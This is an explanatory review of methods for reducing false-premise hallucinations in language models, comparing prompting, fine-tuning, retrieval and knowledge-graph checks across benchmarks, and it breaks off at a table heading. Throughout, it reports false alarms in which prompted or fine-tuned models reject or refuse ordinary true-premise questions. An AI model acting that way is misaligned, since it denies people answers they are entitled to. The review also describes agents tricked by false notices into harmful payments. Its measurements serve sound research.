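# Fixes for false-premise hallucinations in language models: prompting, fine-tuning, retrieval and internal interventions

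## False-premise questions and how a fix is tested

A false-premise question takes something untrue for granted. What a question takes for granted is called its premise, or presupposition. For example, asking why a chemist won a prize in 1950 presupposes that the chemist won it that year. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often respond to false-premise questions with false-premise hallucinations, which are answers that treat the premise as true and invent or repeat false content to fit it.

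*Whispers that Shake Foundations* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates false-premise hallucination with Albert Einstein, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics for 1921. A model that gives the right year when asked for it may still repeat the error when a question dates the prize to 1920.

Some fixes have the model do a premise check, judging whether a question's presuppositions are true before answering it. This is done with an instruction in the prompt or by fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Other fixes use retrieval, which fetches text or database facts from outside and gives them to the model along with the question. Yuan and colleagues instead alter the model's internal computation. All of these fixes can cause the opposite mistake, a false alarm, in which the model rejects a true premise. Most questions people ask are true-premise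 questions, whose presuppositions all hold, so false alarms can easily do more harm than the fix does good. In August 2026, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen measured both the benefit and the false alarms for all these kinds of fix in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*.

### Two causes

A model may accept a false premise because it lacks the correct fact, or because it has learned the fact but fails to use it. If the model has learned the fact, a better prompt, some fine-tuning or a change to its internals might get the model to use it. FAITH, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, is a fix of this sort. It blocks a few attention heads, small units that move information between the words of a text. If the model lacks the fact, it needs retrieval, or it should answer that it cannot tell whether the premise is true. A prompt that merely instructs it to be suspicious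 will produce guesses, some of which will flag true premises as false.

Yuan and colleagues give direct evidence that models fail on false-premise questions about facts they can state correctly. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. They asked the model about the subject and relation, and kept the fact only if the answer contained the correct object. Then they replaced the object with a wrong one and put the altered fact into a question template, such as one asking why a person won a prize they did not win. Llama-2-13b, a 2023 model from Meta, correctly answered all 4,004 direct questions but only 24.3% of the matching false-premise questions.

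The 100% follows from the selection, which excluded any fact the model got wrong. The meaningful result is the drop, because the model still got about three in four questions wrong after ignorance had been ruled out, as far as one correct answer can rule it out.

The figures do not measure how often each cause operates in ordinary use, but the way the data was built gives a hint. Yuan and colleagues kept 457 of 930 facts about prizes for the 13-billion-parameter model and 237 of 950 for the 7-billion-parameter version (parameters are the adjustable numbers set in training). Presumably the models could not state most of the discarded facts even when asked directly. Newer and larger models store more facts, so a larger share of their errors should come from failing to use facts they have stored, at least where those facts are well known.

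### The test sets

Six collections of questions recur in this research. Hu and colleagues built FalseQA in 2023 from premises any adult would recognize as false, such as that the sun has eyes. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) note in *MultiHoax* that recent models handle these easily. CREPE contains questions people asked on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five"; one asks how power plants store current, when in fact they don't store it. (QA)² uses real search-engine queries. A few of its false premises can become true with time, such as that a television season is coming to a streaming service.

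Syn-QA² is a synthetic dataset that swaps names in Wikidata facts to produce pairs of true-premise and false-premise questions. Some are absurd, such as one about the year in which Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. For Cancer-Myth, a language model wrote patient-style questions from 994 common myths about cancer, and physicians then verified the questions. KG-FPQ, like Syn-QA², derives its false premises from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts.

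### The August 2026 comparison

Wang and colleagues used four of the six sets: CREPE, (QA)², Syn-QA² and Cancer-Myth. They left out FalseQA and KG-FPQ because they needed sets with both kinds of question and a written statement of each false premise. They tested four small open-weight models (Gemma 4 E4B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B) and one larger commercial model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The baseline was direct answering, where the model simply receives the question. They compared it with prompts that ask for a premise check, automatically optimized prompts, pipelines that list the presuppositions and check each one, fine-tuning, and FAITH. They fine-tuned only Qwen2.5 7B because their computing power was limited. They also varied how many retrieved passages the models received.

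Each answer got a score from 1 to 5, except gibberish, which scored 0 and was left out of the averages. On a false-premise question, an answer scored 1 if it ignored or reinforced the false claim, 3 if it doubted the claim without refuting it, and 5 if it clearly said the claim was false and explained why. On a true-premise question, an answer scored 1 if it wrongly said the premise was false or refused to answer for that reason, and 5 if it responded without needless doubt.

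The second scale measures only false alarms and needless hedging on true-premise questions. The judge does not receive the correct answers, so a direct but wrong reply can still score a 5. High scores therefore do not show that the model answered correctly.

The judge was Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five language models under test. Judging was easier than answering, because the judge's instructions stated the false claim in each false-premise question and identified the questions that had none. To check the judge, three graduate students in language processing each scored 150 answers, half of them to false-premise questions. Wang and colleagues then compared the judge with each student by measuring whose scores were closer to the average of the other two students' scores. Across six comparisons, the judge was at least as close as the student on 86% to 93% of answers, and its rate always equalled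 or exceeded the student's. This is good support for the scores on (QA)², Syn-QA² and CREPE, but the students did not grade Cancer-Myth, which requires medical knowledge. Wang and colleagues also report no separate check of how the judge scores Gemini's own answers.

To estimate how a method would do in real use, they combined the two averages into a weighted score:

weighted score = 0.13 × (false-premise score) + 0.87 × (true-premise score)

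The 0.13 is Wang and colleagues' estimate of how often real questions have a false premise. It comes from WildChat, a large collection of ChatGPT conversations. One of the researchers labelled randomly chosen messages ending in a question mark until 100 had a label, and about 13 were false-premise questions. With a sample of 100, the 95% interval is roughly 8% to 21%. Second annotators agreed with 85% of the labels, so there were about as many disputed questions as false-premise ones. The researcher also discarded questions that only a specialist could judge, and Wang and colleagues expect higher rates in medicine and law, where lay people know less. Earlier collections of natural questions gave higher figures, 21% in a 2021 study by Kim and colleagues and 25% in CREPE.

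The weighted score depends heavily on the assumed share of questions with false premises. At 13%, a fix that gains one point on false-premise questions can lose up to 0.15 points on true-premise ones before the weighted score falls. That limit is 0.33 points at 25% and 0.09 at 8%. At 13%, a model that accepted every premise would score 4.48 out of 5, while one that rejected every premise and explained the false ones perfectly would score 1.52. Gemini 3 Flash, answering Cancer-Myth questions directly, averaged about 2.2 on those with false premises and 5.0 on the others, for a weighted score of 4.63. Even a perfect fix could therefore add at most 0.37, and a loss of 0.42 points on true-premise questions would cancel that gain.

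The formula also gives one accepted falsehood the same weight as one false alarm of the same grade. This seems fair for trivia but is harder to defend when a patient plans treatment around a myth, so a clinic might reasonably choose other weights.

### How often models accept false premises

The direct answers, given without retrieved passages, are the baseline for the fixes. The table gives the percentage of false-premise questions on which each model got the lowest score, meaning that it ignored or reinforced the false claim.

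| Test set | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth | 69 | 94 | 94 | 95 | 90 |
| (QA)² | 15 | 47 | 46 | 56 | 50 |
| Syn-QA² | 24 | 32 | 33 | 21 | 18 |
| CREPE | 26 | 48 | 69 | 65 | 55 |

Cancer-Myth is unusual because most of its questions ask for practical help and contain the myth only as background. A model can help with the request without addressing the false premise, but such an answer counts as a failure on the scale.

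In the Syn-QA² row, OLMo accepted fewer false premises than Gemini, but all four small models did worse than Gemini on the true-premise half of the set. OLMo got the lowest score on 53% of those questions, Qwen on 36%, Llama on 31% and Gemma on 21%, against 8% for Gemini. When the small models saw unfamiliar names, they rejected true and false premises alike, although no one had asked them to check anything. With only false-premise questions in the test, this would have looked like skill at spotting false premises.

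False-premise hallucinations also occur in products already on people's devices. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the on-device model of roughly 3 billion parameters that Apple makes available to app developers. The model gave confident, invented answers to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions (95% interval 60.0 to 77.3), where "confident" means it rated its own certainty at 80 or more out of 100. It declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable control questions, so it was not refusing at random.

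Three other small models failed far less often on the same questions: Gemma-3-4B on 26.4%, Llama-3.2-3B on 12.7% and Ministral-3B on 7.3%. Pandey and colleagues ran these three through a hosted service rather than on a device, which may explain part of the gap. Their grading is also more lenient than the 1–5 scale, because a bare refusal counts as a success. Failure rates from different test sets can't be compared directly, and the lenient grading probably helps explain why a 3-billion-parameter Llama looks so much better here than the larger Llama does in the table.

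Premises that no single fact refutes are harder still. MultiHoax consists of 700 questions with such premises, covering seven countries and ten subjects. One question is which Iranian wrestler won the men's 125 kg freestyle gold at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. To reject the premise, a model has to identify these as the 2016 Games in Rio and then recall that no Iranian won that class there. Each question offers three plausible names or facts and the option "I do not know", which is always the right choice.

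Shafiei and colleagues tested six models in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right option 46% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Pro 29% and GPT-4o 23%, where random guessing would score 25%. When a model chose correctly, they asked it to explain why, and no model scored above 26% at identifying the false premise. The test has no true-premise questions, so a model that always chose the option admitting ignorance would get full marks on the first task. The models are also nearly two years old.

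Stronger models have improved since then, though the evidence is weaker. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports results on BullshitBench, a set of questions that make no sense. Before the third quarter of 2025, models from every vendor accepted such questions at least half the time. Late that year, Anthropic's Claude models began to push back on more than 70% of them. Arena describes the current version of the benchmark as 100 questions, graded by three model judges that agree about 80% of the time. Spotting nonsense is a different skill from catching a plausible factual error, and a model that challenged every question would score highest on this benchmark too.

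Anthropic tested its April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview more directly on false premises. The model rejected them 80.0% of the time, against 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the results. Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, reached 77.2%, according to *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026). So some of the best models of spring 2026 still failed to reject about one false premise in five.

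Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, lists no separate false-premise test among its honesty evaluations. It does report a related weakness in Mythos 5.1, which is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert things it knows are false when it judges the falsehood fairly harmless.

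## Prompting or training a model to check premises

The easiest fix is to tell the model in the prompt to look for false premises before answering. This works with any chatbot and leaves the model unchanged. But when Vu and colleagues added an explicit premise check to the prompt in *FreshLLMs* (2023), performance on questions with valid premises fell, according to Xu and Ma's *DecoPrompt* (2024). Later prompts are more elaborate, and the August 2026 comparison covers three of them.

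### From a warning to an optimised prompt

Self-Dual-Critique, which Rui Wang and others proposed in 2024, is a single instruction that asks the model to first check the request for factual errors or harmful information. If the model finds an error, it should reject the request and point out the error. Otherwise, it should answer normally.

FP Identification, from a 2025 paper by Zijie Wang and Eduardo Blanco, has two steps. The model first sees a few worked examples and judges, yes or no, whether the question contains any false assumptions. If the verdict is "no", it answers the question as usual. If the verdict is "yes", it gets a second prompt stating that the question contains at least one false assumption and asking for an explanation. Because the second prompt presents the verdict as fact, a mistaken "yes" strongly pushes the model to invent a false assumption.

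GEPA writes the prompt automatically. It starts from a plain instruction to answer questions and tries it on training examples. A language model then describes what went wrong and proposes a revised prompt. GEPA repeats this cycle until it reaches a set limit, keeping several of the best prompts so that it doesn't get stuck revising a mediocre one. Cancer-Myth had already used GEPA, and Wang and colleagues later ran it with a limit of 500 evaluation calls. They tuned one prompt on false-premise questions only and another on both kinds of question. Gemini 3 Flash graded the attempts during tuning as well as the final answers, so the tuned prompts may partly fit the way that model grades.

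The table shows Gemini 3 Flash's scores without retrieved passages, on the scale from 1 to 5. The averages and weighted scores are calculated from the percentages that Wang and colleagues report for each grade. The weighted scores assume that 13% of questions have false premises.

| Method | Cancer-Myth: false premises | Cancer-Myth: true premises | Cancer-Myth: weighted | CREPE: false premises | CREPE: true premises | CREPE: weighted |
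|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 | 3.86 | 5.00 | 4.85 |
| Self-Dual-Critique | 3.16 | 3.90 | 3.80 | 3.38 | 4.69 | 4.52 |
| FP Identification | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 | 4.34 | 2.89 | 3.08 |
| GEPA, false-premise questions only | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 | 4.33 | 4.45 | 4.43 |
| GEPA, both kinds | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 | 4.30 | 4.60 | 4.56 |

On Cancer-Myth, FP Identification raised the share of false premises that Gemini fully corrected from 29% to 92%. It also led Gemini to reject 94% of the true-premise questions outright, whereas Gemini rejected none when answering directly.

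GEPA tuned only on false-premise questions has a milder form of the same problem. Compared with direct answering, it gains 2.71 points on each false-premise question and loses 2.44 on each true-premise one. If p is the share of questions with a false premise, the two methods score the same when 2.71p = 2.44(1 − p), or p ≈ 47%. The estimated share among real questions is much lower, at 13% to 25%.

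The trade-off was better on the small model Gemma 4 E4B, where the same kind of tuning raised the false-premise average from 1.17 to 3.93 and lowered the true-premise average from 5.00 to 4.21. At those scores, tuning improves the overall average if more than about 22% of questions contain false premises. A cancer information service whose users believe many myths might benefit, though nobody has measured the rate of false premises in such a service.

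Adding true-premise questions to the tuning data removed most of the damage on Cancer-Myth. The resulting prompt scores 0.01 points higher than direct answering there, which could easily be chance with 100 test questions of each kind. It would score lower than direct answering if fewer than about 12% of questions had false premises. On CREPE it scores 0.29 points lower than direct answering. On Syn-QA² it raised full corrections from 76% to 94%, but it also raised outright rejections of true-premise questions from 8% to 28%. Scores on (QA)² hardly changed, perhaps because that set has only 16 questions of each kind to tune on.

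Self-Dual-Critique did not even reliably help with false premises. On CREPE, Gemini accepted 36% of them with the instruction and 26% without it.

### Why asking the model is a weak check

All these prompts rely on the model's judgment of the premise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, July 2026) measured how good that judgment is. Wagner took 500 false-premise and 500 ordinary questions from CREPE and asked five open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters whether each question rested "on a false or mistaken premise". The models had to answer yes or no, and Wagner recorded the probability each gave to "no".

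The score is the chance that a randomly chosen ordinary question gets a higher probability of "no" than a randomly chosen false-premise question. A perfect check scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Four of the models scored between 0.64 and 0.67. The fifth, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 0.43, slightly worse than chance, because it classified nearly every question as sound. A simple classifier based only on which words a question contained scored 0.59, so asking the model added little. Qwen2.5-7B gave "no" an average probability of 0.93 on ordinary questions and 0.84 on false-premise ones.

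With a signal this weak, telling a model to be suspicious mostly makes it object more often, whether or not the premise is false. Wagner tested this on 120 questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones. Without special instructions, Llama-3.1-8B explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When told to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions. In one of these mistaken challenges, it claimed that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of false premises and 78% of sound questions, so its challenges did not help distinguish the two.

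If 13% of questions have false premises, only about one in six of Llama's challenges would be to a question with a false premise. Even when the premise is false, Llama's correction may be wrong. An automatic comparison with CREPE's reference corrections confirmed 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises, although it missed some correct answers that were worded differently.

The August 2026 results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this account. With FP Identification and no passages, Qwen rejected 93% of true-premise questions on Cancer-Myth but only 1% on CREPE. On CREPE it also accepted 63% of false premises, about as many as with direct answering. It seems to have labeled almost every Cancer-Myth question as having a false premise, and almost no CREPE questions.

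Wagner's models are small, and larger ones may judge premises better. Gemini 3 Flash can partly tell true premises from false ones on CREPE, where FP Identification raised its full corrections from 70% to 81%. But 60% of its answers to true-premise questions still got one of the two lowest grades. Signals read from inside a model separate true-premise from false-premise questions somewhat better than its answers do.

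### Step-by-step reasoning

A one-word verdict gives a model no room to recall and compare facts. Reasoning models might do better because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, May 2026) tested this on roughly 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge.

Each claim appears in five versions of increasing strength. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile, the first version is a neutral question about whether this is true. The second expresses a tentative belief in the claim, and the third a firm one. The fourth is a request for help with an article confirming the claim, and the fifth is a demand for a report confirming it. The table gives the percentage of answers that disagreed with false claims in the first and fifth versions. "Off" means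 minimal reasoning for GPT-5 Mini, and "on" means medium reasoning for GPT-5 Mini and GPT-OSS.

| Model | Neutral, off | Neutral, on | Demand, off | Demand, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9 | 84.0 | 45.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.7 | 84.7 | 57.2 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2 | 79.2 | 54.3 | 63.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 73.2 | 78.9 | 46.5 | 52.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.7 | 80.0 | 36.5 | 55.2 |
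| GPT-OSS 20B | 72.7 | 78.8 | 15.5 | 29.6 |

Reasoning helped most of these models more when the presupposition was strong, but it did not stop the decline. At the fourth level, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with reasoning, disagreeing with 68.1% of false claims compared with 73.6% without it. The two strongest levels also ask the model to write a text instead of answering a question, so part of the drop may come from models following that instruction.

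Averaged over the five strengths, reasoning lowered Qwen 3 8B's agreement with true claims from 76.8% to 69.8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 70.4% to 82.8%.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57%, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning but then endorsed the claim, and in 43% it had presented the evidence selectively or misrepresented it. Additional reasoning can help a model notice an error, but the model can also use it to defend the error.

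Wang and colleagues found that reasoning did not generally help Gemma 4 E4B either. When the model was given no passages, turning reasoning on raised the share of false premises it accepted from 94% to 97% on Cancer-Myth, from 47% to 53% on (QA)² and from 48% to 56% on CREPE. The share fell only on Syn-QA², from 32% to 29%.

### Rewording the question

DecoPrompt does not ask the model to judge anything. Xu and Ma noticed that models hallucinate more often on false-premise prompts whose wording is improbable to them. They measure this with an average they call entropy. For a prompt of m tokens (words or pieces of words), written x₁ to xₘ:

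entropy = −(1/m) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token given the tokens before it, so a prompt full of unexpected words has high entropy. A paraphrasing model rewrites the user's question several times. The answering model then computes the entropy of the original and each rewrite, and answers the version with the lowest entropy.

In one example, the prompt stated that Alexander Whitley "holds the distinctive identity" of inventor of the ZeroGravity Boot, a product that does not exist. Llama-2-13b made up a career for him. With a plainer wording, which had an entropy of 0.673 instead of 0.682, the same model objected that it had no record of such an inventor.

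Xu and Ma tested four models from 2023 on two sets of 1,000 questions, using only facts that the models handled correctly when asked directly. On the set with invented people, hallucinations fell from 38.1% to 10.0% for Vicuna-13b and by 4 to 12 percentage points for the other three. On the second set, which credits real books to the wrong celebrities, they fell by 0 to 9 points. The first result somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the rewrites came from the ten sentence templates used to build the test.

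Commercial models often don't provide access to the probabilities that the method needs. Xu and Ma therefore tried using one model's entropy to choose the wording and another model to answer, but this usually cut hallucinations by less than 2 points. DecoPrompt may cause few false alarms because it adds no instruction to be suspicious, but they didn't test it on true-premise questions.

### Fine-tuning

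Fine-tuning aims to make models check premises without being told to. Hu and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with FalseQA. They trained models on false-premise questions paired with corrections and true-premise questions paired with answers. They also mixed in school science questions from the ARC-DA dataset so that the models would keep their general ability to answer questions.

Wang and colleagues applied this recipe to Qwen2.5-7B, once with CREPE and once with Cancer-Myth. They used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. On Cancer-Myth without passages, the model before fine-tuning fully corrected 1% of false premises. The fine-tuned model fully corrected 62% and corrected another 27% with minor flaws. It also rejected all 100 true-premise questions, and its weighted score fell from 4.49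 to 1.43.

The training did not improve the model's results on CREPE. The model accepted 68% of false premises, up from 65% before training, and its average score on true-premise questions fell from 4.92 to 4.76.

The choice of training examples may explain the Cancer-Myth result. Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its true-premise questions, so Wang and colleagues took all the true-premise examples from ARC-DA. Every cancer question in training therefore had a false premise, and every science question had a true one. A model could fit this data perfectly by objecting to every cancer question.

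Nobody has tested that explanation, but two other results are consistent with it. In CREPE, the true-premise and false-premise questions come from the same forum, so the topic doesn't show which is which, and the model learned nothing useful there. When the fine-tuned model received all the available passages on Cancer-Myth, it still rejected every true-premise question, yet it ignored or reinforced the false claim in 82% of the false-premise questions. It may have been objecting to something other than the false claim, although the long input could also have impaired its performance.

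Training on matched questions should make such a shortcut harder. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) built true-premise and false-premise questions about the same kinds of image content. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, first on worked answers and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded the correct format, the correct verdict and coherent reasoning.

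Both kinds of verdict became modestly more reliable. When the model called a premise false, it was right 86.2% of the time, up from 84.0%, and when it called a premise true, it was right 74.9% of the time, up from 70.9%. The test questions came from the same automatic process as the training questions, so the figures don't show whether the skill carries over to questions that people write.

In *Beyond Belief* (October 2026), a study of models that act on false notices, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues also used matched examples. The models had simulated tools for payments, messages, web forms and calendars, and could do harm by, for example, paying a fraudulent bill. The researchers fine-tuned two models to refuse when given any of 249 false notices and to take the correct action when given any of 249 genuine counterparts.

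On 204 attacks adapted from real scams and false claims, harmful actions fell from 77.5% to 27.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 86.8% to 15.5% for Gemma-2-9B. Correct actions on genuine requests barely changed for Llama, at 96.6%, but dropped from 97.5% to 83.9% for Gemma. In control models trained only on genuine notices, harmful actions rose above 97%. The reverse happened in the Cancer-Myth run, where every cancer example called for an objection and the model objected to everything.

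Those results depend on the model first rating how credible the notice is. Without that step, the fine-tuned Llama still took the harmful action in 70.9% of cases and Gemma in 43.8%, and Llama's improvement varied widely between training runs.

A warning in the prompt again reduced correct actions as well as harmful ones. Harmful actions by Gemini-3.6-Flash fell from 29% to 7% on a separate set of 196 false notices, while correct actions on the genuine counterparts fell from 89% to 48%. Recognising a falsehood also did not guarantee a safe response. Without a warning, the five models that Kanaan and colleagues tested carried out between 27% and 99% of the harmful requests whose notices they had just rated untrustworthy.

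## Checking premises against retrieved evidence

Retrieval can supply facts the model lacks. The simplest method adds retrieved passages to the question and lets the model answer as usual. A more elaborate system lists the question's presuppositions and checks each one against the evidence before answering.

### Adding passages to the question

In the August 2026 comparison, the models answered with no passages, with four passages chosen for similarity to the question, or with every passage collected for that question. Gemini 3 Flash could also search the web. The table shows the percentage of false premises that Gemini fully corrected.

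| Test set | No passages | Four passages | All passages | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-QA² | 76 | 80 | 78 | 89 |
| Cancer-Myth | 29 | 34 | 40 | 29 |
| CREPE | 70 | 51 | 49 | 70 |

Questions in Syn-QA² are about single facts, such as who a person's parents were, which a search can check directly. On Cancer-Myth, Gemini probably searched for the practical help requested and not for the myth the question assumed. The drop on CREPE is harder to explain. A passage on the right topic often contains nothing about the questioner's mistake, and it may lead the model to explain the topic instead of correcting the mistake.

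Adding passages from web search slightly raised Gemini's weighted score on Syn-QA², from 4.57 to 4.64, without making it reject more true-premise questions. It rejected 8% of them both with and without search.

Small models can accept many more false premises when given more text. On Syn-QA², adding all the passages raised the share of false premises accepted from 21% to 80% for Qwen, from 33% to 84% for Llama and from 32% to 86% for Gemma. Small models also produced more gibberish with all the passages, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the limited length of text these models can handle. On Cancer-Myth, OLMo produced only gibberish. Using four passages was safer. On (QA)², it lowered acceptance by 7 to 17 percentage points for three of the four small models and left Gemma's almost unchanged.

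Whether evidence helps, and by how much, depends on its quality. Wang and Blanco (2025), in *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*, asked GPT-4o whether questions from (QA)² contained a false assumption. It was right 72.3% of the time without evidence, 76.5% with sentences retrieved from Wikipedia, and 86.0% with evidence people wrote for the question. When GPT-4o wrote its own evidence, accuracy fell to 67.0%.

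### Listing and checking the presuppositions

The pipeline of listing a question's presuppositions, checking them and then answering goes back to *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021). The paper used grammatical rules to extract presuppositions. From "which" in the title question, for example, the rules produce "some linguist invented the lightbulb". Of 162 presuppositions produced this way, 83% were valid. Others were ungrammatical or wrong, as when the rules turned "Bachelor's degree" into the claim that "Bachelor" has a "degree".

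A second model then compared each presupposition with every sentence of one Wikipedia article. If any sentence supported the presupposition, the system labelled it verifiable. Otherwise, the system replied that the question was unanswerable because it "could not verify" the presupposition. Five raters compared replies to 100 such questions and preferred this explanation to a simple statement that the question was unanswerable.

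The checking step was weak from the start. The best checker labelled 79% of presuppositions correctly, while always choosing the more common label would have scored 78%. The researchers had already corrected the extracted presuppositions by hand, so extraction errors don't explain the weak result.

*PreWoMe* (Han, Park and Lee, 2023) uses a language model for every step. The model lists the question's presuppositions, and the system always adds the presupposition that the question has a single, clear answer. The model then writes "feedback" on whether any presupposition is false, and an "action", which is an instruction for answering. For a question about "the only Indian to win the Oscar for music", the feedback was that "only" was wrong, and the action was to correct this and answer accordingly.

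The original PreWoMe retrieved no evidence, so GPT-4 had to check the presuppositions from memory. It extracted them accurately, with 391 of 395 sampled presuppositions correct. Its feedback was less reliable, identifying 74.4% of false-premise questions. It also wrongly reported a false premise in 6.6% of ordinary questions and called another 18.5% ambiguous. The ordinary questions came from biomedical experts and the false-premise questions from search engines, so the two kinds may have been easier to tell apart than they would be in practice.

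PreWoMe's feedback improved GPT-4's answers to false-premise questions when the feedback was correct, but made them worse when it was wrong. When GPT-4 classified a question correctly, its answer's word overlap with the reference answer was 30.5, compared with 22.4 without PreWoMe. When it misclassified the question, the overlap was 21.9, compared with 24.0 without PreWoMe.

Wang and Blanco brought retrieval back and broke questions into smaller assumptions, an average of 4.7 for each. Their system handles "When did the San Andreas Fault last erupt?" as follows:

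1. GPT-4 turns the question into a statement: "The San Andreas Fault has erupted before."
2. The system searches Wikipedia with the question or the statement and keeps up to ten of the most relevant sentences. These explain that the fault is a transform fault, where no lithosphere (the Earth's rigid outer layer) is lost, and that most volcanic activity happens where lithosphere is being destroyed.
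3. GPT-4o lists the assumptions: that the fault is a geological feature, that it can erupt, and that it has erupted at a known time.
4. The model judges each assumption against the evidence. It accepts the first and rejects the other two.
5. The system passes a question as sound only if every assumption is true. This one fails, so the answer names the false assumptions.

Rewriting a question as a statement and checking only that statement would miss some false premises. For example, "Why can bald people grow beards?" becomes "Bald people can grow beards", which is true. The false premise is the unstated assumption that head hair and facial hair are the same. Without retrieved evidence, listing assumptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on FalseQA from 73.8% to 82.9% but slightly lowered it on (QA)², from 72.3% to 71.4%.

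The rule in step 5 makes false alarms more likely as the list of assumptions grows. If a checker accepts each true assumption with probability a, and its errors are independent, a question whose n assumptions are all true passes with probability aⁿ. With a = 0.95 and n = 5, that is 77%. Real errors are not independent, and many assumptions are too obvious for the checker to get wrong, but it still has to be very accurate to check a long list without raising many false alarms.

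### Checking against a knowledge graph

Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, check a question against a knowledge graph instead of passages. GPT-4o-mini first rewrites the question as a logical form, which consists of a relation and the things it connects. Asking whether *The Return of the King* was nominated for the Academy Award for Best Director becomes, with the names shortened:

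Nominated("Return of the King", "Best Director")

Two annotators graded 100 of these conversions each and found no errors.

The system then searches the graph for the facts most similar to the logical form. One version turns the logical form and each fact into a list of numbers and picks the closest fact. Another, G-retriever, selects a small connected group of relevant facts. A third, based on the methods GraphRAG and ToG, has a language model score how helpful the candidates are.

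GPT-4o-mini uses the retrieved facts and the logical form to judge whether the question contains a false premise. If the answer is yes, the system appends the note "This question contains a false premise" to the question, without identifying the premise. Any chatbot can serve as the answering model, since the method needs no training or access to the model's internals.

Qin and colleagues tested this on questions about the arts from KG-FPQ. With G-retriever, the system detected 94.4% of false premises, while simply asking GPT-4o-mini detected 44.4%. The closest-fact version detected 60.0%, and the version that used language-model scoring detected only 8.9%. SAC3, an existing method that checks for inconsistent answers across rewordings and models, detected 81.1% but wrongly flagged 26.7% of true premises.

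The final answers improved less. The table gives the percentage that were correct. The warning prompt included a note that the question might contain a false premise, "majority vote" used the most common of three answers, and "facts only" supplied the retrieved facts without a verdict.

| Model | Direct | Full method | Warning prompt | Facts only | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.8 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 90.5 | 86.7 |
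| GPT-3.5 | 93.3 | 94.3 | 93.3 | 90.5 | 92.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7 | 89.5 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.6 | 89.5 | 86.7 | 71.4 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4 | 95.2 | 86.7 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 89.5 | 91.4 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 90.5 |

Perplexity AI, a commercial search-based chatbot, scored 91.4%. With GPT-4o-mini, the plain warning did as well as the whole system. Qin and colleagues also tried contrastive decoding, which changes how the model picks its words and needs access to its word probabilities. It scored 84.8% with Llama and took 10.6 seconds per question after retrieval, compared with 0.6 seconds for their method.

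These results are weak evidence about ordinary questions. Every test question is a yes/no question about whether a claim is true, such as whether Hercules is a cast member of *The Return of the King*. None of them takes a false claim for granted, and when the claim is false, the right answer is just "no". The data set also has six altered questions for each true one, so a model that always answered "no" would score about 86%, more than GPT-4o-mini scored when answering directly.

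The test may also have been very small. Qin and colleagues describe a set of 4,969 questions and report gains consistent with that size, such as 427 more correct answers for GPT-4o-mini. But every accuracy in the table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 105, and most of the detection rates fit a set of 90 questions with false premises and 15 with true ones. An extra test with longer questions used "the first 105 questions". If the main test was the same size, GPT-4o-mini gained nine correct answers and the other models gained between one and three.

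Results on true premises were unstable. When Llama-3.1-8B replaced GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the G-retriever version accepted only 40% of them. When GPT-4o-mini checked longer, more natural versions of the questions, it detected 97.8% of false premises but accepted only 46.7% of true ones. FEVER, a larger and more established collection of claims, gives better evidence for the logical form. Retrieval with the original wording detected 96.1% of false claims and accepted 61.2% of true ones, while retrieval with the logical form detected 94.1% of false claims and accepted 83.7% of true ones.

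### Why pipelines reject true premises

The August 2026 comparison tested pipelines on questions that contain real presuppositions. The table gives Gemini 3 Flash's average scores on a scale of 1 to 5, calculated from the reported percentages. "List and check" updates the 2021 pipeline by using a language model for every step.

| Method | Cancer-Myth: false premises | Cancer-Myth: true premises | Cancer-Myth: weighted | Syn-QA²: false premises | Syn-QA²: true premises | Syn-QA²: weighted |
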